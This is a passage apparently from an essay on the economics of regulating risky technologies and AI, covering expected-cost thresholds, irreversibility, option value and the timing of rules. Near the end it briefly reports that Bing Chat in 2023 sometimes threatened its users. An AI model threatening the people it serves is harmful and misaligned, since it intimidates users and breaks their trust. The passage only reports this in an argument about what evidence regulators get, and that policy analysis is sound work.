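Doing nothing is now best only if p is below 0.5/80, or 0.625%, because above that the first and cheapest step saves more than it costs. That is a quarter of the original threshold. Jones's break-even risk for AI also depended on what the first dollar would buy. But the change can also favour less regulation. The full rule is best only if p is above about 4.4%, so if p is 3%, a government that compares the full rule only with doing nothing will adopt a stricter rule than it should.

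The threshold is low only if a cheap first step is available. If any rule at all requires an inspectorate that costs $0.1 billion, doing nothing is best up to about 1.6%. Some protections also work poorly when applied partially. A quarantine that half the travellers can avoid may prevent far less than half of an epidemic, in which case the choice is close to all or nothing. Just above the threshold, the gains from regulating are small. At 1%, a government that does nothing gives up only $15 million.

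Opponents of regulation sometimes object that a mild rule will grow into a strict one, and the calculation can include that risk. At 2%, the mild rule gains $0.2 billion and the full rule loses $0.4 billion, so the mild rule is worth adopting unless the chance of it becoming the full rule is more than about one in three.

### When the price depends on the danger

The cost of a rule that delays a technology can depend on whether the technology is dangerous, which nobody knows. If it is harmless, the delay deprives people of useful products. If it is dangerous, they may lose much less, because the first accident would have driven the products off the market anyway.

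Let C_s be the cost of the rule if the technology is harmless and C_d its cost if the technology is dangerous, meaning that the disaster will happen unless something prevents it. Inaction still has an expected cost of pL. The rule has an expected cost of

(1 − p)C_s + p[C_d + (1 − e)L].

Setting the rule's cost below pL and collecting the terms in p gives p(eL − C_d) > (1 − p)C_s. As long as eL is larger than C_d, the rule is therefore cheaper when

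p/(1 − p) > C_s/(eL − C_d).

The left-hand side is the odds that the technology is dangerous. If the rule costs $2 billion in both cases, the odds must be better than 2 to 78, the familiar 2.5% probability. If the rule costs nothing when the technology is dangerous, the threshold falls only to about 2.4%. If instead the rule costs $4 billion when the technology is harmless, the threshold nearly doubles, to 4.9%. People who argue about the cost of a rule should therefore concentrate on its cost if the technology is harmless.

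The exception is a technology that is dangerous because it is powerful, so the dangerous version is also the most useful. If the rule would cost $60 billion in lost benefits when the technology is dangerous, the probability of disaster needed to justify it rises to about 9%. If those lost benefits would exceed the $80 billion of damage the rule prevents, no probability of disaster justifies it.

Inaction can also have a cost when the technology is harmless. Customers may avoid a safe product because nobody independent has checked it, and companies may postpone investment because they expect a rule but don't know what it will require. Suppose this hesitation costs $1 billion and the rule would end it. The numerator falls from 2 to 1, and the threshold to about 1.3%. If the hesitation costs more than $2 billion, the rule is worth adopting even if everyone knows the technology is safe. Whether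 rules reassure people is a factual question, and a rule that sounds like a warning might frighten customers instead.

The harm from a mistaken decision also depends on distortions already in the market, as Carlton (2023) discusses for antitrust law. A tax or a firm's market power can already hold a price above the cost of making one more unit. In the textbook case, with a straight demand curve and constant costs, the loss to society grows with the square of that gap, so widening it from $1 to $2 does three times as much harm as widening it from zero to $1. The same is true whether a regulator wrongly allows a merger that raises prices or wrongly imposes a rule that does.

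### Costs that change with time

Suppose the government waits five years. By then companies have built factories around the technology and millions of people use it, so the rule costs $6 billion instead of $2 billion. It is also too late to prevent some of the harm, so the rule prevents only 40% of the expected loss instead of 80%. The threshold is now 6/(0.4 × 100), or 15%.

At a 5% probability, the rule would have gained $2 billion at the start, but after five years it would lose $4 billion. Officials would then be right to leave the rules alone, even though their predecessors were wrong to wait. New evidence could still justify the rule, but only if it tripled the estimated probability, to 15%.

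David Collingridge, a British writer on technology policy, described the general problem in *The Social Control of Technology* (1980). While a technology is new, people can change it cheaply but can't foresee the harm it will do. By the time the harm is obvious, the economy has come to depend on the technology, and changing it is slow and expensive. One of his examples was an early British royal commission on the motor car, which thought the most serious problem was the dust cars threw up from untarred roads.

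People often cite Collingridge's dilemma as a reason to regulate early, but the dust example suggests the opposite. A rule written in those years would have cost little, but it would have dealt with dust. If officials know so little now that their rule would prevent only 10% of the loss, the threshold today is 20%, which is higher than the 15% they will face in five years. The dilemma is therefore a reason to act early only when officials already have a fair idea of what to require. Collingridge himself put more weight on choosing technologies and policies that are easy to correct later than on predicting harm.

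Waiting can also make a rule cheaper. Suppose that in five years engineers will know which products are risky, so that a narrower rule will cost $1 billion and prevent 90% of the loss. The threshold falls to about 1.1%. At a 2% probability, today's rule loses $0.4 billion and the later one gains $0.8 billion, so the government should plan to adopt the later one. At 5%, today's rule gains $2 billion and the later one gains $3.5 billion, provided that the disaster doesn't happen first. Waiting is still better as long as less than about a third of the danger falls in the first five years. In this example the government learns only how to write the rule, but it might also learn whether the danger is real. The economist Robert Pindyck has modelled this further reason to wait.

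The best choice can change over time even if the danger and the price of protection stay the same. Quiroga and Cerdá (2009), in *Optimal crop protection against climate risk*, extend the cost-loss model to a farmer who decides in each period whether to protect a crop. If bad weather strikes an unprotected crop, the farmer loses all of it and has nothing left to protect. Suppose there are six nights, each with a 15% chance of frost, and protection costs a tenth of the crop's value per night. In the one-night model the farmer should pay, because 15% is more than 10%. Over six nights, the paper's formula implies that the farmer should leave the crop unprotected on the first two and protect it on the last four. Saving the crop on the first night is worth less because the farmer must then pay to save it on later nights. The chance of frost above which the farmer should pay for protection therefore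 falls from 20% on the first night to 10% on the last.

A safety rule that inspectors have to enforce every year resembles the farmer's case in that its costs recur. But a crop is worth something only at harvest, while people benefit every year from not having had a disaster, so early protection is more valuable for a city than for the farmer.

### Disasters of very different sizes

An agency that plans for the average disaster can badly underestimate the average damage. Suppose that an outbreak of average size costs $100 billion and that the cost grows with the square of the size, because large outbreaks fill hospitals and people then die of treatable illnesses. Suppose also that nine outbreaks in ten are half the average size and cost $25 billion each, while the tenth is five and a half times the average size and costs about $3 trillion. The average cost is then $325 billion, and the threshold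 for the $2 billion rule falls from 2.5% to about 0.8%. Economists call damage convex when it grows faster than the size of the event.

The answer also depends on how quickly larger disasters become less likely. Human height has thin tails, meaning that extreme values become unlikely so quickly that we can ignore the chance of a person five metres tall. Other quantities have fat tails, so their extreme values are rare but much more likely than they would be with thin tails. Suppose there is a 1% chance of a $100 billion disaster, a 0.1% chance of a $1 trillion one and a 0.01% chance of a $10 trillion one. Each adds $1 billion to the expected loss. If an agency considers only the $100 billion disaster, it will find that the rule prevents $0.8 billion of expected loss at a cost of $2 billion, and it will do nothing. If it considers all three, it will find that the rule prevents $2.4 billion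 of expected loss, and it will adopt the rule.

If the pattern continued, each further line would add another $1 billion, and the total would grow until there was nothing left to lose. The Harvard economist Martin Weitzman argued in *On Modeling and Interpreting the Economics of Catastrophic Climate Change* (2009) that something like this happens in the analysis of climate change. He started from 22 studies of how much the world would warm if carbon dioxide doubled. He roughly pooled them, added the methane that thawing ground might release, and put the chance of eventual warming above 10°C at about 5% and above 20°C at about 1%. He called these figures "unbelievably crude", and his main argument doesn't depend on them.

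That argument supposes that changes in living standards follow a bell curve whose width people have to estimate from past experience. No finite record rules out a curve much wider than the past suggests. Averaging over all the widths that might be correct gives a distribution with fatter tails than any single bell curve. Weitzman combined this with the common assumption that a dollar matters more to people the poorer they are. Far out in the tail, the value of an extra dollar rises faster than the probability of a collapse falls. There is then no upper limit on how much people should give up today for one guaranteed extra dollar in the future. Weitzman called this result the dismal theorem.

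He removed the infinity by setting a floor under how poor people can become, and tied the floor to how much society would pay to avoid its own destruction. If a person would pay for survival at a rate of about 100 times their yearly consumption, the floor is 1% of present consumption. At 1,000 times, it is 0.1%. The answer is then finite, but it can still be enormous, and it depends on a number that nobody knows well. He concluded that imposing a limit does not remove the difficulty unless people have strong independent reasons to believe that the damage is limited.

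William Nordhaus of Yale built one of the best-known economic models of climate change. One of his replies to Weitzman, *Economic Policy in the Face of Severe Tail Events* (2010), showed that if Weitzman's assumption about poverty is literally true, a society that could deflect a killer asteroid for $10 trillion would have to pay, however small the probability of impact. It would have to pay even if that probability were one divided by a number with a million zeros. No society behaves like that, and it is hard to believe that any should.

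Nordhaus also showed that fat tails alone do not produce the theorem. In a simplified version, the infinity appears only if people's aversion to risk, measured on a standard scale, is at least one more than the exponent that describes how fast the tail thins out. He estimated that exponent from falls in output per person in 188 countries since 1950, and most of his estimates lay between about 2.3 and 4.5. With an exponent of 3, the infinity requires a risk aversion of at least 4, and Weitzman used 2. Nordhaus also objected that Weitzman had averaged the worst cases of separate climate studies, although combining independent studies should narrow the range. He used 400,000 years of ice-core records to argue that doubling carbon dioxide would not warm the world by more than about 12°C.

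These replies answer the claim of an infinite expected loss more convincingly than the worry behind it. No country since 1950 has lived through 10°C of warming, so we can learn little from their records about its effects, which was Weitzman's point about limited data. Nordhaus also objected that the theorem contains no policy, and this objection matters more for choosing one. The theorem concerns how bad the future might be, but a government needs to know how much of that harm a rule would prevent. If an asteroid is too large for anyone to deflect, the expected loss from it is the same with or without a rule, so it doesn't affect the choice. In the example with three disasters, if the rule could do nothing about the $10 trillion one, it would prevent only $1.6 billion of expected loss, and the government should leave the rules alone after all.

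Nordhaus suggested a practical check, with earthquakes as the example. A city that plans for the worst earthquake in a hundred years might forbid building within 100 metres of a fault. It can then repeat the calculation for the worst in a thousand years, in ten thousand and so on. If the distance stops growing, the extreme cases don't decide the answer. If it keeps growing, to 200, 400 and then 1,000 metres, the answer depends on where the analysis stops, and officials should admit that. Phillips-Robins (2022), in *Catastrophic risk, uncertainty, and agency analysis*, proposes something similar for US agencies. They would still calculate costs and benefits, but would add a written justification whenever the result depends on tiny probabilities of very large losses. He notes that the Supreme Court sometimes lets agencies treat a small, uncertain risk of disaster as zero.

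Best cases can be extreme too. In *Regulating Best-Case Scenarios*, the legal scholar Rowell (2020) argues that governments have learned to study catastrophes but neglect extremely good outcomes, such as a cure for cancer or the end of mosquito-borne disease. She attributes this partly to loss aversion, the tendency to weigh a loss more heavily than an equal gain. Suppose the $2 billion rule would also block a technology that has a one in a thousand chance of producing $1 trillion in benefits. That adds $1 billion to the rule's expected cost and raises the threshold from 2.5% to 3.75%.

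The symmetry between best and worst cases has limits. If a dollar matters more to poor people than to rich ones, a trillion dollars gained is worth less than a trillion lost, and no best case can match the unbounded expected losses of the dismal theorem. But a vaccine that stops a pandemic deserves the same weight as the catastrophe it prevents. Rowell's best cases also don't always favour inaction. She holds that policy can make them more or less likely, so a government may lose one by making no effort to bring it about, just as it may by banning the research.

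### Mistakes that fade and mistakes that last

If costs can change over time, a mistake in one direction may last longer than a mistake in the other, and that could justify a presumption. The best-known argument of this kind is about antitrust law, in Easterbrook's *The Limits of Antitrust* (1984). When a court wrongly condemns a useful business practice, the ruling becomes a precedent, and every other firm must avoid the practice too. If the court instead permits a harmful practice, the firm can charge monopoly prices, but those prices attract competitors, and the harm shrinks. Easterbrook concluded that the rules should lean towards permitting a practice when a judge is unsure.

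Suppose that either mistake a court can make does $1 billion of damage in its first year. If the court wrongly allows a practice, the damage from the resulting monopoly shrinks by a third each year and totals $3 billion. If it wrongly bans the practice, the damage stays the same for ten years and totals $10 billion. The court should then condemn the practice only if it is at least 77% sure that the practice is harmful. This presumption in favor of the practice follows from the expected costs and doesn't require a separate principle.

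Easterbrook's second argument was numerical. Sellers sometimes supply one product only to customers who also take another, a practice called tying. If 5% of these arrangements are harmful and courts err 10% of the time, then out of every thousand they will condemn 45 harmful arrangements and 95 harmless ones. But that does not show that courts should stop, because condemning all 140 is still better than condemning none if the average harmful arrangement does more than about twice as much damage as the average harmless one does good.

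*Taking the Error Out of "Error Cost" Analysis* (2015), by the law professor Jonathan Baker, disputes the claim about how long mistakes last. Baker cites Margaret Levenstein and Valerie Suslow's study of 81 international cartels, groups of firms that agree to fix prices. The cartels lasted more than eight years on average, and the authorities, not competitors, ended most of them, so they might have gone on much longer. He compares them with two bad Supreme Court precedents, which the Court abandoned after seven and ten years. If a monopoly does $1 billion of damage a year for eight years, and a wrongful ban does the same for eight and a half, the court needs to be only about 52% sure before imposing a ban, which leaves almost no presumption against one.

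Baker's evidence on cartels is better than his evidence on precedents. Two rulings that the Court overturned can't show how long a typical bad ruling lasts, because the sample leaves out bad rulings that still stand. The Court's 1911 ban on manufacturers setting minimum retail prices stood until 2007, although the Court began narrowing it within a few years and experts still disagree about whether it was a mistake. *The Easterbrook Theorem*, an article in the Yale Law Journal, also points out that Easterbrook never claimed that markets correct themselves perfectly, only that competition limits the damage. Lambert takes a middle position. He accepts Easterbrook's aim of minimising the total cost of errors and of making decisions, but doubts that wrongful convictions are systematically worse than wrongful acquittals.

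Baker also warns against counting only the mistakes that reach a court. If the penalty for parking in front of a fire hydrant were severe enough, nobody would park there. There would be no trials or wrongful convictions, but a doctor might arrive too late to save a patient. If the city never enforced the rule, there would again be no trials or judicial errors, but some houses would burn down. Similarly, an agency that makes no rules has none overturned, and the harm from its inaction appears in fire or accident statistics rather than in its own record.

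Outside antitrust, Easterbrook's reasoning holds if the harm from a permitted activity fades while the mistaken rule stays. A badly designed consumer product may fit this description, since customers notice the fault and buy something else. The reasoning fails, and can even reverse, when the harm grows with use. A monopoly price attracts competitors that drive it down, but an organism that reproduces does not attract competitors that drive it out. A technology becomes harder to correct as more people come to rely on it, as in Collingridge's dilemma. In such cases the mistaken permission is the one that lasts, so a presumption based on how long mistakes last would favour an early rule.

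### Why a random change loses on average

In *Analytic Conservatism*, Geoffrey Brennan and Alan Hamlin (2004) treat a bias towards the status quo as a central part of the conservative outlook and ask when it is justified. Their defence of it relies on the curvature of value rather than on courts or competition. Suppose that a country's laws do harm equal to the square of their distance from the ideal, and that the country is now three steps away, so the harm is 9. A reform would move it one step, with equal chances of moving towards the ideal or away from it. If the reform helps, the harm falls to 4. If it backfires, the harm rises to 16. The average is 10, which is worse than staying put.

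The loss in this example comes from the shape of the curve, not from anyone's dislike of risk as such. A step away from the ideal loses more than an equal step towards it gains. This explains how a sensible person could prefer the present law without thinking it good.

The strength of this presumption depends on how much the reformers know. In the example, a successful reform gains 5 and a failed one loses 7, so the reform is worth trying if its chance of going the right way is above 58%. For a country ten steps from the ideal, the required chance is only 52.5%. A government with evidence about the right direction can meet either threshold, and most proposals for regulation come with some evidence. The curvature argument counts most against ambitious reforms based on guesswork.

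The argument from curvature also assumes that the country stays where it is if nobody changes the law. If a new technology spreads under an unchanged law and moves the country from three steps away to four, the harm rises by 7, from 9 to 16, whereas a random reform would raise it by only 1 on average. If nobody knows which way the technology will push, leaving the law alone is also a random change, with the same average increase in harm as a random reform when nothing else is changing. Someone who accepts the argument should then look for a change in the law that offsets the technology's effect and keeps the country where it is.

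Taylor (2013), in *Analytic radicalism*, found that the result also reverses if people can leave a place whose institutions get worse, because the most they can lose is the cost of leaving. Suppose that in the example people would leave once the harm passed 10. The reform now leads either to 4 or to 10, an average of 7, so trying it is better than staying at 9. The possibility of leaving can therefore mean that people who are neutral about risk should welcome an experiment. Brooks (2015), in *Analytic conservatism and analytic radicalism*, identified unstated assumptions in both arguments.

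The case for experimenting with rules or technology is stronger when the people who bear the risk can leave. A resident who dislikes Cambridge's laboratory rules can move to another town, and so can a biologist. Nobody could move away from a worldwide epidemic. Bankruptcy also gives a company a way out, because it can lose no more than it owns, but its neighbours can lose more than that. The company may therefore favour an experiment that is a bad bet for society as a whole.

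### The price of another year

A government that leaves the rules alone can usually reconsider next year, so a useful way to judge whether inaction is nearly neutral is to ask what one more year of it costs. Suppose that the 5% chance of disaster and the rule's $2 billion cost are both spread evenly over ten years. The rule's expected net gain is $2 billion over the decade, or about $0.2 billion a year. If nothing else changes, a year's delay costs about $0.2 billion, which a modest advantage from waiting could outweigh. If the chance of disaster is 2.5% instead, the delay has no expected cost.

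These figures assume a steady hazard, repairable damage, and a rule that will be as cheap and effective next year as it is now. Some real cases come close. For example, a city considering a limit on rental scooters can leave its rules unchanged for a year, count the injuries, and then adopt the limit at about the same cost. If the city also learns from the injuries which streets are dangerous, waiting helps, because it ends up with a cheaper rule.

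Under other cost patterns, a year of delay is expensive. If five years of delay raise the threshold from 2.5% to 15%, the government loses the whole $2 billion that an early rule would have gained, though the loss does not seem to fall in any single year. If the worst outcomes are both irreversible and preventable, each year without a rule carries a small chance of a loss that no later rule can repair. And if a mild rule is available at a fraction of the full price, the comparison that found inaction cheaper may have left out the best option. Greenhouse gases combine several of these features. Part of the carbon dioxide that people emit this year will stay in the air for centuries, the power stations they build will run for decades, and some early steps are cheap while later ones are costly. The cost of leaving emissions law unchanged therefore differs from year to year.

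## When is it worth waiting to learn more?

Often the best reason for a government to put off a rule is that it may know more by the time it decides. In 1974 the economists Kenneth Arrow and Anthony Fisher, and independently Claude Henry, showed how to value that knowledge when one of the choices is permanent.

Suppose a country can flood a valley to build a dam now, or decide in ten years. A dam built now earns $1 million in the first ten years. After that, it is equally likely that the dam will be worth $10 million more than the untouched valley or that the valley will be worth $8 million more than the dam. On average the dam is then worth $1 million more, so building now gains $2 million, and building in ten years whatever the country learns gains $1 million. But if the country waits to decide, it will know which case it is in and will build only if the dam is worth more. Waiting therefore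 gains half of $10 million, or $5 million, on average, so waiting is better.

The chance to decide after learning the answer raises the value of waiting from $1 million to $5 million. The extra $4 million is an option value, the value of keeping a choice open until more is known. It exists because the flooding can't be undone, not because the country dislikes risk. If the country could remove the dam and restore the valley for free, it would build now, correct any mistake later and gain $6 million.

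### Two kinds of commitment

The example favours leaving the valley alone because only the dam is permanent. When the choice is about a rule, both options may be hard to undo. *Irreversibilities and the Timing of Environmental Policy* (Pindyck, 1998) describes two irreversible effects that work in opposite directions. A rule may force power companies to buy equipment that cleans their smoke, and they cannot get the money back if the smoke turns out to be harmless. This sunk cost is a reason to wait. But the smoke may also do lasting damage to lakes and forests, which is a reason to act early. An analysis that ignores the sunk cost will recommend the rule too soon, and one that ignores the lasting damage will recommend it too late. The argument from finance that AI bills can wait relies on sunk costs, so anyone who makes it also has to address the lasting harm that waiting may allow.

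Laws can be as hard to reverse as investments in equipment. Christoph Winter and Charlie Bullock argue in *Radical Optionality* that regulatory regimes are harder to change than people expect, and that rules written in advance often fail to address the problems they were meant for. They cite the Audio Home Recording Act of 1992, an American law on home taping that the personal computer soon made mostly obsolete.

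Theory alone does not settle which effect is stronger. The economist Charles Kolstad found that if a policy has no sunk cost, the prospect of learning faster is a reason to pollute less now. Once part of the cost is sunk, uncertainty can be a reason to pollute either more or less. Most later studies of climate policy concluded that people who ignore both irreversibilities will adopt policies too early. Pommeret and Prieur (2009), in *Double Irreversibility and Environmental Policy Design*, challenged this conclusion with a model in which the answer depends on the price of the policy. If cutting emissions later will be cheap, a country can pollute more today. If it will be expensive, the country should pollute less than an ordinary analysis recommends. The model gave the second result with the figures they chose to represent climate change.

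In 2006 Sunstein turned the case for acting early into a legal principle, the irreversible-harm principle. Under it, regulators who are unsure how likely a loss is, and who think it may be irreversible, should be willing to pay something to keep their options open. Because the payment is limited, like the price of a financial option, the principle avoids the fault he found in strong precaution, which forbids every choice. He accepted that precautions can also be irreversible, because a country cannot recover money spent on cutting emissions. Regulators applying the principle therefore count the value of flexibility, but they still have to work out which choice preserves more of it.

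### A policy that passes the test and should still wait

Pindyck (2001), in *Optimal Timing Problems in Environmental Economics*, considers a policy that would permanently stop emissions of 300,000 tons of a pollutant a year, at a one-off cost of $2 billion. Each ton in the environment does $20 of damage a year, and 2% of the pollutant disappears naturally each year. With a discount rate of 4%, the prevented damage is worth $2.5 billion today, so the policy passes an ordinary cost-benefit test by $0.5 billion.

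In ten years, however, people will learn the true damage per ton, which is equally likely to be $10 or $30 a year. If it is $30, stopping emissions at that point will prevent $3.75 billion of damage and gain $1.75 billion after costs. If it is $10, the policy would prevent only $1.25 billion of damage, less than it costs, so the government will not act. A 50% chance of gaining $1.75 billion in ten years is worth $0.587 billion today. Waiting is worth $0.087 billion more than acting now.

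Waiting allows ten years of emissions that do $0.824 billion of damage, and the emissions that continue if the damage proves low add an expected $0.419 billion. But the government saves $1.33 billion on average by paying for the policy later or not at all.

The advantage of waiting is small, and Pindyck shows that either of two changes would make acting now better. If only 1% of the pollutant disappears each year, the policy prevents $3 billion of damage, and acting now is better by $0.162 billion. If instead the government can recover 90% of the cost when it repeals the policy, acting now is better by $0.098 billion. When the damage proves low, the government gets back $1.8 billion and gives up protection worth only $1.25 billion.

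| Version of the example | Gain from acting now | Gain from waiting | Better choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original figures | $0.50 billion | $0.59 billion | Waiting, by $0.087 billion |
| Pollutant disappears at 1% a year | $1.00 billion | $0.84 billion | Acting, by $0.162 billion |
| Repeal recovers 90% of the cost | $0.68 billion | $0.59 billion | Acting, by $0.098 billion |
| Damage will be $0 or $40 a ton | $0.50 billion | $1.01 billion | Waiting, by $0.51 billion |

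In this model, the rate at which the pollutant disappears matters only because it changes the total harm each ton does, so the second row doesn't show that lasting damage is in itself a reason to hurry. A pollutant that disappeared at 2% a year and did a fifth more damage would give exactly the same result. As Pommeret and Prieur point out, the lasting damage in Pindyck's analysis creates no option value of its own.

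With the original cost and timing, the government should act now only if the policy prevents more than about $2.67 billion of damage, compared with $2 billion under the ordinary test. The prospect of learning works like a presumption against the policy, with a multiplier k of about 1.3. Unlike a general presumption, it ends once the information arrives and doesn't apply if none is coming. Pindyck also analyzes a version in which the government can adopt the policy at any time and the uncertainty never ends. In his main case, the damage per ton fluctuates by about 20% a year, and the benefits must be more than twice the cost before acting is best.

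The third row supports rules that cost little to abandon. Acting now is better if the government can recover more than about three-quarters of the cost. A rule with an expiry date, such as the Cambridge moratorium, comes close to this if its main cost is a delay that ends with the rule. Pindyck notes that companies may postpone their investments if they expect a repeal, which increases the share of the cost that can still be avoided. They would presumably also cut less pollution in the meantime, so a rule that everyone expects to lapse may protect people less.

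### The good news principle

In the last row of the table, uncertainty increases but the average damage stays at $20 a ton. Waiting becomes more attractive even though the worst case is worse. Pindyck explains this with what he calls the good news principle, which he adapts from Ben Bernanke's work on investment. A government that acted early will regret it only if the damage proves low, and the lower the damage, the more money it has wasted. The value of waiting therefore depends on the regret it avoids when the news is good.

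The principle holds because the average is fixed, so whenever the worst case gets worse, the best case improves by the same amount. Suppose instead that the high figure rises to $50 while the low one stays at $10, so the average rises to $30, and that today's damage also rises to $30. Acting now then gains $1.75 billion, while waiting gains about $1.42 billion. If scientists discover a new danger and the best case doesn't improve to match, the government has a reason to act sooner.

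The example also assumes that damage is proportional to the amount of pollutant, although Pindyck expects real damage to grow faster than that. It further assumes that the policy would work as well in ten years as it does today, and that no disaster before then could make the later decision irrelevant. The principle is therefore of little use for hazards that could cause such a disaster.

More uncertainty does not always favour waiting, either. In *Uncertainty over Uncertainty in Environmental Policy Adoption*, Basei, Ferrari and Rodosthenous (2023) model a government that does not know whether the harm from pollution is trending up or down, and that learns by watching the figures. The government should wait longer on average if the figures fluctuate more, as in Pindyck's model, but act sooner if the possible trends are steeper in both directions.

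### What waiting has to deliver

Waiting is the better choice in Pindyck's original example partly because the answer is certain to arrive in year ten. Suppose instead that the research might fail, in which case the government would adopt the policy in year ten based on the old average of $20. The policy gains $0.5 billion if adopted now but only $0.335 billion if adopted in ten years, so waiting for research that fails loses $0.165 billion. Waiting is therefore worthwhile only if the research has at least about a two-in-three chance of success.

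The information must also be able to change the choice. If the true damage could only be $18 or $22 a ton, the policy would be worth adopting either way, and ten years of study would lose the same $0.165 billion. Sometimes the information could change the choice for only part of a rule. In another version of the example, the government can cut some of the emissions, and each further ton costs more than the last. If the first ton costs $4,000 to eliminate permanently, waiting is better by $0.068 billion. If it costs $1,000, acting now is better by $0.076 billion, and about 79,000 of the 300,000 tons are worth cutting even if the damage proves low. A government that could act in stages would cut those tons immediately and wait only on the others.

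Waiting also makes sense only if the harm in the meantime is limited. Since waiting is better by only $0.087 billion, a 1% chance of an irreparable $9 billion loss during the ten years would cancel the advantage, if the policy would have prevented that loss. The government must also still be able to act when the ten years are over, and acting may cost much more once an industry has grown up around the hazard.

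A government that waits under these conditions has a policy of accepting some damage or risk in order to learn more. Its critics can reasonably ask how much harm the delay could cause, who is doing the research, and what result would change the government's decision. An official who answers only that more evidence is needed has not given a reason for the delay.

A regulator can restrict an activity while it waits for more information. The Cambridge council put off its final decision in 1976, but it stopped the riskiest experiments while the board of residents studied them. The delay held up researchers' work without exposing the neighbours to extra risk.

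### Learning about AI by waiting and by using it

Economists who apply this reasoning to AI have reached opposite conclusions, mainly because they make different assumptions about where the information comes from.

Acemoglu and Lensman (2024), in *Regulating Transformative Technologies*, model an economy in which each sector can switch from an old technology to a new one that improves faster. The new technology may turn out to be harmful, and if it does, some of the sectors that use it will be unable to switch back. They suggest, for example, that it may be impossible to remove chatbots from secondary schools even after it is clear that chatbots harm learning.

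As time passes without a disaster, people become more confident that none is coming. Suppose they initially think there is a 20% chance that the technology is harmful, and that any harm has about a 10% chance of appearing each year. After ten years without a disaster, their estimate falls to about 8%, and after twenty to about 3%. A sector should adopt the technology once the immediate gain from using it exceeds the expected loss from getting stuck with it. The sectors where it could do the least harm therefore adopt it first. Adoption should usually start slowly and speed up only when people are fairly sure the technology is safe.

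Their most surprising result is that it can be best to adopt a technology more slowly when it improves faster. They assume that the harm grows with the technology's capabilities. Suppose a sector stuck with a harmful technology loses $1 million in the first year, and future losses are discounted at 4% a year. The total loss is worth $50 million today if capabilities grow by 2% a year, and $100 million if they grow by 3%. The gain from using the technology this year is the same either way. Delay also matters less when most of the benefits lie far in the future. The result holds only if the damages are large, and in the early years faster growth can instead justify quicker adoption, because the new technology pulls ahead of the old one sooner.

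Acemoglu and Lensman also find that companies adopt the technology too quickly if they bear only part of the harm. Taxes set separately for each sector could correct this. If a government cannot tailor its taxes, it can still improve on the market by keeping the technology out of the most dangerous sectors until the risk has fallen.

The argument for gradual adoption depends on the simplifying assumption that people learn about a technology's harm at the same speed however widely they use it. Gans (2025), in *How learning about harms impacts the optimal rate of artificial intelligence adoption*, instead assumes learning by doing, in which regulators discover harms from real-world use. This generally favours faster adoption, especially if people can reverse it. His examples of harms include misinformation, disruption to education and the replacement of workers, which Economic Policy's *Learning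 about potential harms from artificial intelligence* describes as hard to assess without releasing a product on the market.

Launching a product widely can reveal its harms sooner. Suppose that a product injures one user in a million each year. With 100,000 users, the first injury takes ten years on average to appear, and with ten million it takes about five weeks. In both cases one person is injured before anybody has a warning, but the larger launch brings the benefits sooner. This advantage shrinks if the cause is hard to find. If investigators need a year to trace the injury to the product, about ten more people will be injured after the large launch and probably nobody after the small one. The advantage shrinks further if users come to depend on the product.

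Small trials can combine some of the benefits of waiting and use. In *The Right Way to Regulate AI*, published by Project Syndicate, Gans favours them over a pause because they can reveal harms while people can still limit the damage. Guerreiro, Rebelo and Teles (2023) propose in *Regulating Artificial Intelligence* that a regulator choose whether to release an algorithm immediately or test it in a supervised trial, then use the trial's results to release or withdraw it. They prefer this to a tax on harm because developers disagree about the risks and a regulator cannot observe developers' beliefs.

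Koh and Sanguanmoo (2026), in *Technology Speed Limits*, model both kinds of learning. In each period, a firm decides how far to scale up a technology, and it can never scale it back. People learn from the scaling and also from the passage of time, since some side effects appear only after years. The firm knows at least as much as the regulator, but it may care less about the harm or capture an outsized share of the gains. Koh and Sanguanmoo show that the regulator's safest policy is an adaptive speed limit, a cap on the technology's scale that the regulator adjusts as evidence comes in. The cap follows the path the regulator would choose if it controlled the technology itself.

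The result is that no policy guarantees a better worst-case outcome than the limit when the regulator does not know how the firm learns or exactly what it wants. A firm that goes more slowly than the limit does no harm, because it does so to keep the chance of stopping if bad news arrives. The limit is also the only policy with this guarantee that the regulator will never have a reason to abandon halfway. If the regulator might abandon the policy, a company might speed up or slow down in the hope of changing the rules.

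In practice, a regulator would have to measure the scale of a technology and enforce the cap on every firm, whereas the model has only one firm. The regulator would also need its own view of the danger. The model is most useful as an answer to the disagreement between Gans on one side and Acemoglu and Lensman on the other, because it does not require anyone to know in advance how much people will learn from use and how much from time. People probably learn more from use than from time about harms such as bad homework help, but use is a poor way to learn about a harm that could kill a large share of humanity, because the lesson would come too late to prevent those deaths.

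### Demanding evidence first

If waiting is worthwhile only when information is on its way, people who want evidence before regulation need to explain who will produce it. In 2024 Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed SB 1047, a California bill on the most expensive AI models, and called for an approach based on "empirical evidence and science". That year the AI researcher Rishi Bommasani and sixteen co-authors argued that risks should meet "a high evidentiary standard" before governments adopt policies that commit them heavily. The investor Martin Casado wanted to keep the existing rules until people understand how much risk AI adds beyond that of ordinary computer systems.

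Casper, Krueger and Hadfield-Menell (2025), in *Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy*, reply that waiting does not by itself produce the evidence, and that the available evidence is biased. Companies choose what to disclose. In 2023 Microsoft's Bing Chat sometimes threatened its users, and Microsoft fixed the problem without publishing a report on the causes. Lawyers advise companies not to put dangers in writing, because a court may later read the documents. Researchers study what they can measure, and many have worked for or received money from the companies a rule would affect. A record without accidents can also mislead. The space shuttle Challenger completed nine successful flights before it exploded in 1986.

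"Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy" separates substantive rules, which restrict what a company may do, from process rules, which make it document and report what it does. A ban on a food ingredient is substantive, and a requirement to print nutrition facts is a process rule. The paper accepts that weak evidence can be a reason to postpone a substantive rule, but treats it as a reason to adopt a process rule. Its fifteen proposals include registering the most advanced models, independent risk assessments, reports of serious incidents and protection for whistleblowers.

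Expected-cost reasoning supports the distinction. When the chance of disaster was equally likely to be 0.1% or 10%, adopting the $2 billion rule had an expected cost of $3.01 billion. If the government could find out which group is right before deciding, it would adopt the rule only in the dangerous case, and its expected cost would fall to $2.05 billion, so finding out is worth $0.96 billion. A reporting requirement with a one-in-ten chance of revealing which group is right would be worth $96 million, as long as the answer came before any disaster and the rule cost no more by then.

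The same calculation limits the argument. Casper and colleagues call the cost of some unnecessary paperwork practically negligible compared with the whole list of risks from AI. But that cost should be compared only with the risk that the paperwork would help reduce, and reports that nobody reads don't reduce any.

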